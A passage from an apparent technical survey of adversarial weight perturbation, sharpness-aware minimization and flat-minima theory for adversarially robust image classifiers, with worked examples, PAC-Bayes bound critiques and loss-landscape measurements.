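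The layer-wise limit removes only part of the problem. In *ASAM*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) point out that single units within a layer can also be rescaled, and that dividing by the whole layer's norm does not cancel this. Suppose a layer has two hidden units, each with one incoming weight of 1. The layer's norm is about 1.41, so with $\gamma = 0.01$ the attacker can change either weight by at most 1.4%. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises the norm of the incoming layer to about 10.05. The attacker can now change the second unit's weight, which is still 1, by up to 0.10, or 10%.

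Kwon and colleagues instead scale the limit to each individual weight, or to each filter (the group of weights behind one output channel of a convolutional layer). In ordinary training, this rescaled sharpness tracked the generalization gap much more closely than sharpness within a fixed radius did, with a rank correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.17. They did not test a layer-wise limit, so how much AWP loses by using one is unclear. Wu and colleagues scaled their landscape plots by filter, so they measured flatness on a slightly finer scale than the one they trained for.

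Later work has changed the limit. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) proposes weight perturbations that adapt to each layer. They are meant for fast adversarial training, in which a model trained with single-step attacks can suddenly lose its robustness to multi-step attacks.

### One training step

With the default settings, AWP handles each batch in four stages:

1. Attack the images with PGD-10, using the current weights $w$.
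2. Compute the gradient of the batch's loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights. In each layer, scale this gradient to length $\gamma\|w_l\|$ and take it as $v_l$.
3. Move the weights to $w + v$ and compute the gradient $g$ there, on the same attacked images.
4. Take an ordinary descent step with learning rate $\eta$, then remove the perturbation.

The last stage is

$$w \leftarrow (w + v) - \eta\, g - v$$

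The $v$ terms cancel, so the update simplifies to $w - \eta g$, as the same reviewer noted. The longer form follows the order in which the program moves the weights, updates them and moves them back.

Suppose a layer has just two weights, $w = (3, 4)$. Their norm is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so with $\gamma = 0.01$ the perturbation can have a length of at most 0.05. If the loss rises fastest in the direction (0.6, −0.8), which has length 1, then

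$$v = 0.05 \times (0.6,\, -0.8) = (0.03,\, -0.04)$$

and the perturbed weights are (3.03, 3.96).

The next gradient depends on the shape of the loss. Suppose that, for these attacked images, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 2.4)^2 + 5(w_2 - 4.08)^2$, which curves ten times more steeply along $w_2$ than along $w_1$. Its gradient at (3, 4) is exactly (0.6, −0.8), and at the perturbed weights it is (0.63, −1.2). With a learning rate of 0.01, the full update runs as follows:

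| Stage | Weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 4) | 0.212 |
| Add the perturbation | (3.03, 3.96) | 0.270 |
| Descend with the gradient found there | (3.0237, 3.972) | 0.253 |
| Remove the perturbation | (2.9937, 4.012) | 0.199 |

Without the last stage, the loss would end up higher than it started, because the uphill shift of 0.05 is larger than the descent step.

Ordinary adversarial training would have moved the weights from (3, 4) to (2.994, 4.008). AWP moves the first weight 5% further than that and the second 50% further. The extra movement is largest in the direction where the loss curves most sharply, which is how the perturbation steers training away from narrow valleys.

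A rough formula shows what AWP penalises. For one layer and a small perturbation, the worst-case loss is about

$$L_{\text{adv}}(w) + \gamma\,\|w\|\,\|\nabla_w L_{\text{adv}}(w)\|$$

In the example this gives 0.212 + 0.05 = 0.262, and curvature accounts for the rest of the rise to 0.270. AWP therefore acts approximately like a penalty on the length of the gradient, and the penalty grows with the size of the weights.

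The procedure makes three approximations. PGD attacks the original network, so the images in the third stage are not quite the worst ones for the perturbed network. The weight attack takes a single step, and the update treats $v$ as a constant although it depends on $w$. The algorithm allows several steps on the weights, or several rounds in which PGD attacks the perturbed network, but neither helped much in Wu and colleagues' tests. The default version needs only one more forward and backward pass per batch than ordinary adversarial training.

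### Adding AWP to TRADES and MART

AWP can be added to other forms of adversarial training by substituting their attack and loss, because the procedure does not require the loss to be plain cross-entropy on attacked images.

When AWP is combined with TRADES, the input attack stays the same, and the weight attack raises the whole TRADES loss. That loss includes a term for clean images, so clean images also pass through the perturbed network. The weight attack can raise the loss by making the network misclassify clean images or by making its outputs more sensitive to attack. In plain AWP, the weight attack raises only the loss on attacked images.

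For MART, PGD finds adversarial examples by maximizing the cross-entropy as usual, and the full MART loss determines both the weight perturbation $v$ and the weight update. Wu and colleagues also applied AWP to a method that trains on extra machine-labelled images with the TRADES loss.

In all these versions, every example in the batch contributes to the choice of $v$. A later method, *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (RWP), bases the perturbation only on attacked images with a small loss.

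### Sharpness-aware minimization

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) published nearly the same weight attack in the same year, for ordinary training. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* introduces SAM, which has this objective on clean images:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(w+v,\, x_i,\, y_i)$$

They add a standard penalty on large weights. Like AWP, SAM takes one step uphill, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

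$$v = \rho\, \frac{\nabla_w L(w)}{\|\nabla_w L(w)\|_2}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla_w L(w+v)$$

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, call AWP "an almost identical algorithm" to sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), with a different purpose. They also mention a third group that proposed a similar method at about the same time. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, describe SAM as a constant penalty on the gradient norm, much like the approximation for AWP.

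Besides lacking an input attack, SAM differs from AWP mainly in how it limits the perturbation. SAM's radius $\rho$ is a fixed limit for all the network's weights together, and Foret and colleagues recommend 0.05 as a default. If the two weights (3, 4) were the whole network, SAM would produce the same perturbation as AWP did above, (0.03, −0.04). For weights of (30, 40), AWP's limit would grow to 0.5, while SAM's would stay at 0.05. In a network with many layers, SAM also applies most of the perturbation to the layers with the largest gradients, whereas AWP sets a separate limit for each layer.

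SAM computes two gradients per update instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation required for training. For a fair comparison, Foret and colleagues also trained the networks without SAM for twice as many epochs and reported the better result. With strong data augmentation, SAM reduced the test error of a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%. On ImageNet, it reduced the error of a ResNet-152 from 20.3% to 18.4%.

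SAM also helps when some training labels are wrong. When Foret and colleagues randomly changed 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, ordinary training reached 68.8% accuracy on correctly labelled test images and SAM reached 93.4%. Dong and colleagues offer one explanation of robust overfitting in adversarial training, which is that networks memorise labels that do not fit the attacked images. If weight perturbation hinders this memorisation, it could reduce robust overfitting for reasons largely unrelated to flatness. The label experiment used clean images, though, so it only makes this explanation plausible for AWP.

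### How many examples should share a perturbation

The objectives of AWP and SAM are defined using the weight change that is worst for the entire training set. In practice, the algorithms compute this change for one batch at a time, because a pass over all the data before every update would be too slow. For SAM, using single batches turned out to be essential.

Foret and colleagues trained small networks using a separate weight perturbation for each group of $m$ examples, and found that networks trained with smaller groups tended to generalise better. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that sharing a perturbation among 128 examples substantially improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Computing one perturbation for the full training set hardly improved it, and neither did adding random noise to the weights. *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*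 (2025) also describes the full-data version as offering little or no improvement.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that small groups help by steering training towards different solutions, and they prove an effect of this kind for a simple class of linear networks. They also tested two other explanations. The first is that a single gradient step finds the worst case more accurately for a small group. For large groups, the rise in loss after one step could indeed be ten times smaller than after 100 steps, but using ten steps in training did not noticeably reduce the test error. It mainly lowered the best radius on CIFAR-10 from 0.1 to 0.05. The second is that the benefit is a side effect of batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales signals using statistics from the batch. They ruled this out because small groups still helped in networks without it.

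The extreme case is a separate perturbation for every example, which Zhou and colleagues tried to approximate with less computation while fine-tuning language models. Their method computes one shared perturbation, giving more weight to examples whose gradients change quickly, but weights all examples equally in the update. GAIRAT instead leaves the attack unchanged and reweights the update. Zhou and colleagues' method consistently outperformed SAM on language tasks, with 18% extra computation on average.

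The group size can also change unintentionally. When several processors split a batch, each usually computes a perturbation from its own part of the data, so training on eight processors instead of one can mean that one-eighth as many examples share each perturbation. All these experiments trained on clean data, so the best group size for AWP could be different. Still, they give a reason to doubt that solving AWP's written objective more faithfully would work better.

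### Weight attacks compared with input attacks

Since weights and inputs multiply each other inside a network, perturbing one partly resembles perturbing the other. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, illustrate this with a single linear layer that computes $Wx$. A change $\delta$ in the input and a change $V$ in the weights give

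$$W(x + \delta) = Wx + W\delta, \qquad (W + V)\,x = Wx + Vx$$

For any one image, some weight perturbation $V$ has the same effect on the layer's output as a given input perturbation $\delta$. But $V$ also acts on every other image in the batch, where it may be harmless or helpful, whereas input perturbations can be tailored to each image.

The resemblance is strong enough for SAM to provide some robustness without training on attacked images. Yihao Zhang and colleagues tested this with AutoAttack, limiting the $\ell_2$ norm of the pixel changes (the square root of their summed squares) to 32/255. Robust accuracy was 3.4% after ordinary training and 25.4% after SAM, and clean accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.7%. Adversarial training with $\ell_2$ attacks reached 57.5% robust accuracy but only 64.2% clean accuracy. The attack was weak by the field's standards; Wu and colleagues used a limit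 four times as large, 128/255, to measure $\ell_2$ robustness.

Yihao Zhang and colleagues also analyse a simple linear classifier. Its input has one reliable feature, which usually indicates the correct class and which a small attack cannot reverse, and many weak features, which a small attack can reverse. They measure robustness by the ratio of the classifier's weight on the reliable feature to its total weight on the weak ones. If $\eta$ is the average strength of a weak feature and $\epsilon$ the perturbation limit, adversarial training multiplies this ratio by $\eta/(\eta - \epsilon)$. SAM multiplies it by about $1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\epsilon^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, adversarial training doubles the ratio, while SAM raises it by less than 0.2%.

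Both the analysis and the experiment suggest that small weight perturbations are a poor substitute for input attacks, although the comparison is not entirely fair because a change of 0.05 in a weight is not directly comparable to a change of 0.05 in an input. These findings support AWP's design, which keeps the full input attack and uses the weight attack only to help robustness carry over to new images.

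AWP and GAIRAT alter different parts of the update, so one training run can use both. *Geometry-Aware Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (Jiang and Chiang, 2024) combines the two ideas. The table compares the original methods with ordinary adversarial training and SAM.

| Method | What it perturbs | For whom the change is worst | Limit | Weight update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | Inputs | Each image separately | $\epsilon$ for every pixel value | Gradient on attacked images, all weighted equally |
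| GAIRAT | Inputs | Each image separately | $\epsilon$ for every pixel value | Gradient on attacked images, with more weight on those that PGD fools in few steps |
| AWP | Inputs, then weights | Each image for the inputs, the whole batch for the weights | $\epsilon$ for every pixel value, $\gamma\lVert w_l\rVert$ for each layer | Gradient on attacked images at $w+v$, applied to $w$ |
| SAM | Weights | The whole batch, or one processor's part of it | $\rho$ for all weights together | Gradient on clean images at $w+v$, applied to $w$ |

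## Mathematical arguments for flat minima and robustness

The theory is almost entirely about perturbing the network's weights. AWP came with a mathematical argument that flat minima generalize better. GAIRAT has no equivalent argument, because no theorem determines the function it uses to weight training examples. The usual generalization bounds also assume a training loss that weights every example equally, so they do not apply directly to a loss reweighted by $\kappa$.

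### What a PAC-Bayes bound guarantees

A generalization bound is an upper limit on test error that researchers can compute from the training data. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a probability distribution over networks rather than to a single network. Adding random noise $u$ to the trained weights $w$ gives such a distribution, and the bound limits the average error of the noisy networks. Researchers must also choose a second distribution, called the prior, without using the training data. The bound increases with the KL divergence between the two distributions. A network that tolerates a lot of noise can have a wide distribution, which gives a smaller divergence than the narrow distribution needed when a network works only with very precisely set weights.

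Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, used this to connect flatness with generalization. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* applies their bound to the adversarial loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\text{test loss at } w+u] \;\le\; L_{\text{adv}}(w) + \Big\{\mathbb{E}_u[L_{\text{adv}}(w+u)] - L_{\text{adv}}(w)\Big\} + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln(2n/\zeta)}{n}}$$

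Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\zeta$ is the small probability that an unrepresentative training set makes the bound fail.

The first term is the training loss, which in this argument is the share of training images on which some allowed attack can fool the model. AWP instead trains with cross-entropy. The same mathematics applies to clean and adversarial loss, because the worst-case error on one image is still either 0 or 1. However, the adversarial version requires the true worst-case error, which PGD can only underestimate.

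The term in braces is the expected rise in loss when Gaussian noise is added to the weights. It resembles the flatness term in the AWP objective, except that it takes an average instead of a maximum. The square root is the complexity term, which grows with the distance from the prior.

### Checking the complexity term

Suppose both clouds are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the prior centred on zero and the noisy networks centred on $w$. The KL divergence between them is $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Wu and colleagues make the noise proportional to the length of the weight vector, $\sigma = \alpha\|w\|$, which gives

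$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\|w\|^2}{2\alpha^2\|w\|^2} = \frac{1}{2\alpha^2}$$

The length cancels and the complexity term becomes a constant. They conclude that the expected rise in loss controls the robust generalization gap.

Their paper gives the constant as $1/(2\alpha)$, without the square. The conclusion still holds because both expressions are constant, but the size of the bound changes greatly. The table gives the complexity term for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and $\zeta = 0.05$.

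| $\alpha$ | With the printed $1/(2\alpha)$ | With the correct $1/(2\alpha^2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 1.27 |
| 0.001 | 0.41 | 12.6 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is vacuous. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the misprint makes a vacuous bound look useful.

The prior must also not depend on the training data, but a prior with $\sigma = \alpha\|w\|$ does, through $w$. The usual fix for this technical gap is to choose a grid of possible values for $\sigma$ in advance and add a small term to the bound to account for selecting among them.

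### How much noise the bound needs

An $\alpha$ of 0.1 would add far too much noise to a network the size of ResNet-18. Each weight receives noise of size $\alpha\|w\|$, so with $d$ weights the whole noise vector has a length of about $\alpha\|w\|\sqrt{d}$. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 3,300. Even at $\alpha = 0.01$, the noise vector would be about 33 times as long as the weight vector and would erase everything the network had learned.

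The calculation can also start from the size of the perturbation. AWP typically moves each layer by up to 1% of its length. Random noise of that relative length corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.000003, which gives a complexity term of about 4,200. With noise as long as the weight vector, the term is still 42.

Better choices of noise and prior can tighten PAC-Bayes bounds considerably. Neyshabur and colleagues mention work that optimises the noise numerically, though they add that even this way of combining sharpness and KL divergence does not give a tight bound. The AWP argument uses the simplest noise and prior, and its bound gives no information about the error rate for networks of this size.

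### From average noise to the worst shift

The last step in the argument replaces the average over random noise with a maximum, which can't be smaller than the average if it covers every shift the noise can produce. But AWP searches only a small region around the weights, and Gaussian noise with $\alpha = 0.01$ nearly always lands about 3,300 times further out than AWP's usual limit of 1%. If the noise is small enough to stay inside AWP's region, the step is sound for practical purposes, but the complexity term is then in the thousands. The bound also limits the average error of noisy copies, not the error of the noise-free network that people use.

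An experiment by Wu and colleagues points to the same weakness. Training with random weight noise barely improved test robustness when the noise was up to 30% of the weights' length, and reduced it from 60% upwards, while worst-case shifts of 0.1% to 1% helped. They present this as an advantage of AWP, which it is, but it also suggests that a bound on average loss is the wrong explanation for that advantage, because training with random noise should work if average loss under random noise is what matters.

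Theorems with a worst case in them do exist. The one that accompanies SAM, as Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, restate it, limits the test loss at $w$ itself:

$$L_{\text{test}}(w) \;\le\; \max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} L_{\text{train}}(w+v) + h\!\left(\frac{\|w\|^2}{\rho^2}\right)$$

The function $h$ is increasing, so a smaller search region again means a larger penalty. This theorem is about clean images.

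Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, bound the worst case rather than the average. They limit how far the gap between two class scores can move when an attacker can change every weight in one layer by up to a fixed amount. The bound is the product of the allowed change, the size of the signal entering the layer, and the norms of the layers after it, so an early error can grow as it passes through the network. They too assume clean inputs, but let each example have its own worst weight change, whereas AWP uses one change for the whole batch.

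### Ranking networks with a loose bound

A generalisation bound can be far too large and still correctly rank networks by how well they generalise. Neyshabur and colleagues tested this on clean inputs by training networks on CIFAR-10 subsets with either true or random labels. Nothing learned from random labels can generalise. Sharpness alone did not identify the networks that generalised better among the smaller ones, because those trained on random labels were less sharp than those trained on true labels. Plotting expected sharpness against KL divergence separated the two groups.

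In another test they trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones. Every network classified the 10,000 images perfectly, but test error rose with the number of random labels. Sharpness again predicted this rise poorly, and the combined measure did better. The combined measure failed in a third test, on networks of different widths trained on handwritten digits. Test error kept falling as the networks grew, while the measure fell only up to 128 hidden units.

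*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) describes these tests as small in scale and limited to correlation. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile. Flatness therefore needs to be combined with at least a measure of weight size, as it is in later theory for adversarial training.

### The Weight-Curvature Index

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, start from a similar bound but let each layer $k$ have its own noise variance $\sigma_k^2$. The part of the bound that depends on this choice is

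$$\frac{\|W_k\|_F^2}{2\lambda\sigma_k^2} + \mathrm{Tr}(H_k)\,\sigma_k^2$$

where $\|W_k\|_F$ is the length of the layer's weights and $\lambda$ is a constant. $H_k$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the adversarial loss with respect to those weights. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, adds up the curvature along every weight. More noise makes the weight-size term smaller and the curvature term larger. The best compromise makes them equal, and their sum is then $\sqrt{2/\lambda}$ times $\|W_k\|_F\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)}$. Adding up the layers and dropping the constant gives the Weight-Curvature Index:

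$$\mathrm{WCI} = \sum_k \sqrt{\|W_k\|_F^2 \cdot \mathrm{Tr}(H_k)}$$

A layer of length 5 with a Hessian trace of 4 contributes 10. Multiplying that layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes the first layer's length to 50 and its trace to 0.04, but its contribution is still 10.

This invariance holds only when whole layers are rescaled, as with AWP's perturbation limit. For example, a layer of two units, each with one incoming weight of 1 and a curvature of 1, contributes $\sqrt{2 \times 2} = 2$. Rescaling only the first unit by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but raises the contribution to $\sqrt{101 \times 1.01} \approx 10.1$.

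The derivation assumes Gaussian noise, a bounded loss (cross-entropy has no upper limit) and a training run that has converged to a point where the gradient is close to zero. More seriously, Xu and Zhang leave out a term called the "perturbation discrepancy", the difference between the expected robust loss of the trained network and that of its noisy copies. They argue from earlier work that this term shrinks as the increase in loss under noise gets smaller. Without it, the index does not bound the robust generalization gap of the trained network.

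They tested the index by tracking it through 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. It rose with the robust generalization gap during robust overfitting, though with large fluctuations that they could not explain. Weight size mattered most early on, and curvature did after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. The same pattern appeared with weight penalties and with two kinds of data augmentation. They expect AWP to reduce both weight size and curvature but discuss this only in words. Wu and colleagues had found smaller weights in the deeper layers of networks trained with AWP, which gives a little support to the claim about weight size.

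Xu and Zhang also used the index to control training, adjusting the learning rate after epoch 100 whenever the index exceeded a threshold. Robust accuracy at the end of training rose from 46.4% to 53.0%, but the best checkpoint improved only from 53.0% to 53.8%, so early stopping already provides most of the benefit. Shrinking the learning rate enough late in training would limit overfitting regardless of what triggered the reduction, so the experiment needs a control that uses the same learning rates without the index. Computing the Hessian traces also made CIFAR-10 training about six and a half times slower.

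### S2O and correlated weights

The bounds so far treat the noise on different weights as independent. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and describes the noise in layer $l$ by a correlation matrix $R_l$, whose entries measure how strongly the noise on each pair of weights is correlated. These correlations are the "second-order statistics" in the method's full name.

Their main theorem covers ReLU networks under $\ell_2$ input attacks. Its training error is stricter than usual, because an attacked image counts as correct only if the right class wins by a margin $\mu$. In outline, the theorem states

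$$\text{robust test error} \le \text{robust margin error} + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{-\sum_l \ln\det R_l + (B+\epsilon)^2\,\Phi + \ln(Kn/\zeta)}{\mu^2\, n}}\right)$$

where $B$ is the largest input length, $K$ is the number of layers, and $\Phi$ combines the layers' weight norms with the size of the correlations. Unlike the AWP bound, this one applies to the trained network itself. It gets there by requiring noise too weak, at least half the time, to change any output by more than a quarter of the margin.

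The determinant of a correlation matrix is 1 when the noise is uncorrelated and smaller otherwise. For two weights with correlation 0.9, the determinant is 0.19, which adds 1.66 to the numerator. Lower correlations give a smaller bound, so Jin and colleagues conclude that training should reduce correlations.

Training that reduces correlations need not improve the best bound available from this PAC-Bayes theorem. Whoever applies the theorem chooses the noise, and can choose uncorrelated noise for any network, whatever its weights. Both places where correlations enter the bound are smallest with that choice. The bound is also very loose. $\Phi$ contains the product of the squared spectral norms of all the layers (a spectral norm is the most a layer can stretch its input), and 18 layers with a norm of 2 would make that product about 69 billion.

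A second theorem covers noise that depends on both clean and attacked images. It assumes that the overall correlation matrix is a weighted average of the clean and attacked matrices. This does not hold automatically, because the covariance of a weighted sum normally has squared coefficients and cross terms.

Getting from the theorem to a usable method takes several more approximations:

1. Replace the determinants and spectral norms with the sum of squared correlations. Jin and colleagues justify this for matrices in which all the correlations are equal, and with simulations of 10,000 small matrices.
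2. Estimate the noise covariance as the inverse of the Hessian, a standard technique called the Laplace approximation.
3. Split the Hessian into one factor from the layer's incoming signals and one from the loss, and keep only the signals.
4. Compute the penalty for the last layer only.

The resulting penalty lowered the estimated correlations. On CIFAR-10 with a PreAct ResNet-18, it raised robust accuracy against PGD-20 from 52.8% to 55.1%, and against AutoAttack from 47.1% to 48.3%. Each epoch took about 19% longer.

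When Jin and colleagues tripled the penalty's strength, the robust generalization gap shrank from 6.4 to 5.1 points, but, contrary to what the theory suggests, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 46.5%, below that of ordinary adversarial training. Adding S2O to TRADES with AWP raised AutoAttack accuracy from 51.7% to 52.4% on the ResNet-18. On a wider network, it raised PGD-20 accuracy by 1.5 points but lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 56.2% to 55.9%. S2O often helps a little, but these results do not show that it helps by tightening the bound.

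### Does SAM alone protect against input attacks?

A different line of theory asks whether perturbing weights can itself produce robustness to changed inputs. Yihao Zhang and colleagues call the relation between SAM and adversarial training a duality, and support it with their linear model of one reliable feature and many weak ones. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. The reliable feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, and each of the $N$ weak features is $\eta y$ plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. Ordinary training gives this ratio between the weight on the reliable feature and the total weight on the weak ones:

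$$\frac{\ln p - \ln(1-p)}{2N\eta}$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the reliable feature counts about 15 times as much as a weak one. Adversarial training at $\epsilon = 0.05$ doubles this ratio, because the attack halves the average strength of every weak feature. Robust accuracy provably rises with the ratio until the ratio reaches its adversarial training value.

SAM also raises the ratio. Accuracy falls more slowly when the reliable feature has too much weight than when it has too little, so guarding against a shift in either direction pushes the weight up. Wei and colleagues get the direction of the effect right, but their published factor of $1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\epsilon^2$ is wrong. In their proof, the slope of the accuracy function contains $\exp(-w^2/2N)$, but later steps use $\exp(-w^2)$. Keeping the original expression gives $1 + \epsilon^2/(3N)$, which is an increase of less than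 0.001% with 100 weak features and $\epsilon = 0.05$.

The model therefore predicts that SAM alone should give some robustness, but far less than the experiments showed. Wei and colleagues trained PreAct ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with PGD-10. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 1/255 | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | $\ell_2$, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
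| Ordinary | 94.6 | 39.6 | 8.9 | 51.7 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.4$ | 94.7 | 56.1 | 15.6 | 64.4 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ limit 1/255 | 93.7 | 86.4 | 75.5 | 86.4 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ limit 8/255 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 78.4 | 80.8 |

SAM clearly helps against the weakest attack, but most of that protection is gone at a perturbation limit of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. Adversarial training with a limit of 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by about one point and is nearly five times as robust as SAM at 2/255. However, SAM needs much less computation, with two gradients per update instead of the eleven for PGD-10 training.

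The gain also appeared when Yihao Zhang and colleagues used AutoAttack, so it is not an artefact of PGD. With an $\ell_2$ limit of 32/255, SAM raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 31.7% to 51.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it rose from 2.5% to about 10%. Their headline result is a rise from 3.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100, but the baseline was a network trained with the Adam optimiser. Plain stochastic gradient descent reached 11.4%, so about a third of the apparent gain comes from the weaker baseline.

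The benefit also varies with the architecture. On CIFAR-10, SAM added 12 points for a PreAct ResNet-18 but fewer than three for a wider ResNet and for DeiT, a vision transformer. SAM lowered accuracy on images with ordinary damage, such as fog and snow, from 34.9% to 32.6%.

They also tested AWP under the same weak AutoAttack. Adding it to $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 79.5% to 80.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.5% to 82.0%. Adding it to $\ell_2$ adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 84.8% to 86.3% and clean accuracy from 89.2% to 89.7%. Weight perturbation improved robust accuracy far less in networks already trained on attacked images than in ordinary ones.

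## Measurements of the loss landscape across trained models

The PAC-Bayes bounds are too loose to settle whether flatness matters for networks of realistic size, so the evidence for it comes largely from measurements. Researchers have trained many networks, measured how quickly the adversarial loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values, and checked whether the flatter networks are more robust. Early studies found a clear link, but a much larger study in 2023 mostly did not.

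### Plots along random directions

A plot of a landscape with 11 million dimensions can only show a thin slice. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* plots the adversarial loss along a straight line through the trained weights:

$$g(\alpha) = L_{\text{adv}}(w + \alpha d)$$

Wu and colleagues drew the direction $d$ at random and rescaled it so that its component for each filter had the same norm as that filter's weights. A given $\alpha$ therefore changes every filter by the same relative amount. For each $\alpha$, they reran PGD against the perturbed network. The curves had similar shapes across ten random directions.

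Two earlier groups looked for a link between flatness and robust generalization and found none. They attacked the images once, using the original weights, and reused those images at every point along the line. An attack tailored to one set of weights works less well on another, so they severely underestimated the loss away from the original weights. According to *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025), Hessian-based measurements still generally keep the adversarial examples fixed.

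Using fresh attacks, Wu and colleagues found that the loss landscape became sharper as robust overfitting set in. They found the same with two other architectures, on SVHN and CIFAR-100, under $\ell_2$ attacks and with smoother learning-rate schedules. They also compared finished networks and found that TRADES, MART, training with extra machine-labelled images and early stopping all gave a flatter landscape and a smaller robust generalization gap than plain adversarial training. The flatter the landscape, the smaller the gap.

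Early stopping gave the flattest landscape and the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but not the highest test robustness. A small gap is therefore not enough to show that a network is robust, because a network that fits its training data badly can also have one.

### Average-case and worst-case flatness

Judging such curves by eye is unreliable. Stutz and colleagues found that small batches or a different optimiser made a network more robust while its landscape looked less flat. They replaced the plots with two numbers, both computed on test images:

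$$F_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_v\big[L_{\text{adv}}(w+v)\big] - L_{\text{adv}}(w), \qquad F_{\text{worst}} = \max_v L_{\text{adv}}(w+v) - L_{\text{adv}}(w)$$

Each number is a rise in loss, so a low value means a flat landscape. The average-case and worst-case measures both use AWP's layer-wise limit on the shift $v$, with the fraction written as $\xi$. For the average case, they used ten random shifts with $\xi = 0.5$. For the worst case, they searched for the most harmful combination of weight and pixel changes, with a far smaller limit on the weight shift. Their paper gives this limit as 0.00075 in one place and 0.003 in another, both below AWP's usual 0.01.

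The relative limit makes the measurements insensitive to the scale of the weights. When Stutz and colleagues halved or doubled the weights of every convolutional layer, batch normalisation cancelled the change and robustness stayed the same. The worst-case value stayed between 6.48 and 6.50, while the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, another common measure of sharpness, ranged from 505 to 7,936.

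"Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima" (Stutz et al., 2021) measures flatness in more than 70 ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with different methods, learning rates, batch sizes, weight decay, augmentation and activation functions. Average-case flatness of the robust loss (cross-entropy on attacked test images) had a correlation of 0.85 with the robust loss itself, compared with 0.54 for worst-case flatness. Average-case flatness of the clean loss had a correlation of only 0.27 with the robust loss, so measuring flatness without attacking the inputs is a poor substitute.

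The table shows some of these networks. Robust accuracies are under AutoAttack, and the flatness values are for the end of training.

| Training | Robust accuracy, early stopping | Robust accuracy, end | Average-case rise in loss | Worst-case rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra machine-labelled images | 51.1% | 51.1% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AutoAugment (heavy augmentation) | 46.5% | 46.0% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
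| AWP | 46.4% | 45.7% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Random label noise | 44.5% | 43.8% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| TRADES | 46.6% | 43.3% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Entropy-SGD (seeks wide valleys) | 43.1% | 41.4% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Label smoothing | 46.0% | 38.8% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| Plain adversarial training | 45.4% | 37.2% | 1.21 | 6.48 |

The weaker result for the worst case is a problem for AWP because it trains against worst-case shifts. Noise may be part of the reason, since retraining the plain network changed its worst-case value from 6.49 to 5.1. But five other methods in the table reached a lower worst-case value than AWP without training against such shifts.

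In plots along adversarial weight directions, the AWP network looked "particularly sharp", although its worst-case value was less than half that of plain adversarial training. Both findings can be right, because the plots extended to shifts of 2.5% of a layer's weight norm, while the worst-case measurement covered at most 0.3%. The loss could be flat close to the weights and steep further out.

There are also reasons to discount the 0.85. With ten classes, guessing uniformly gives a loss of 2.3, and overfitted networks often have a higher loss because they are confidently wrong. Reducing a loss that high mostly makes the errors less confident. Label smoothing, which trains towards less certain labels, nearly halved the average-case value but raised final robust accuracy by only 1.6 points.

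Confidence can affect both of the correlated quantities. Doubling a network's logits leaves its predictions unchanged but raises the loss on misclassified images and makes that loss more sensitive to weight shifts. The layer-wise limit does not cancel this effect.

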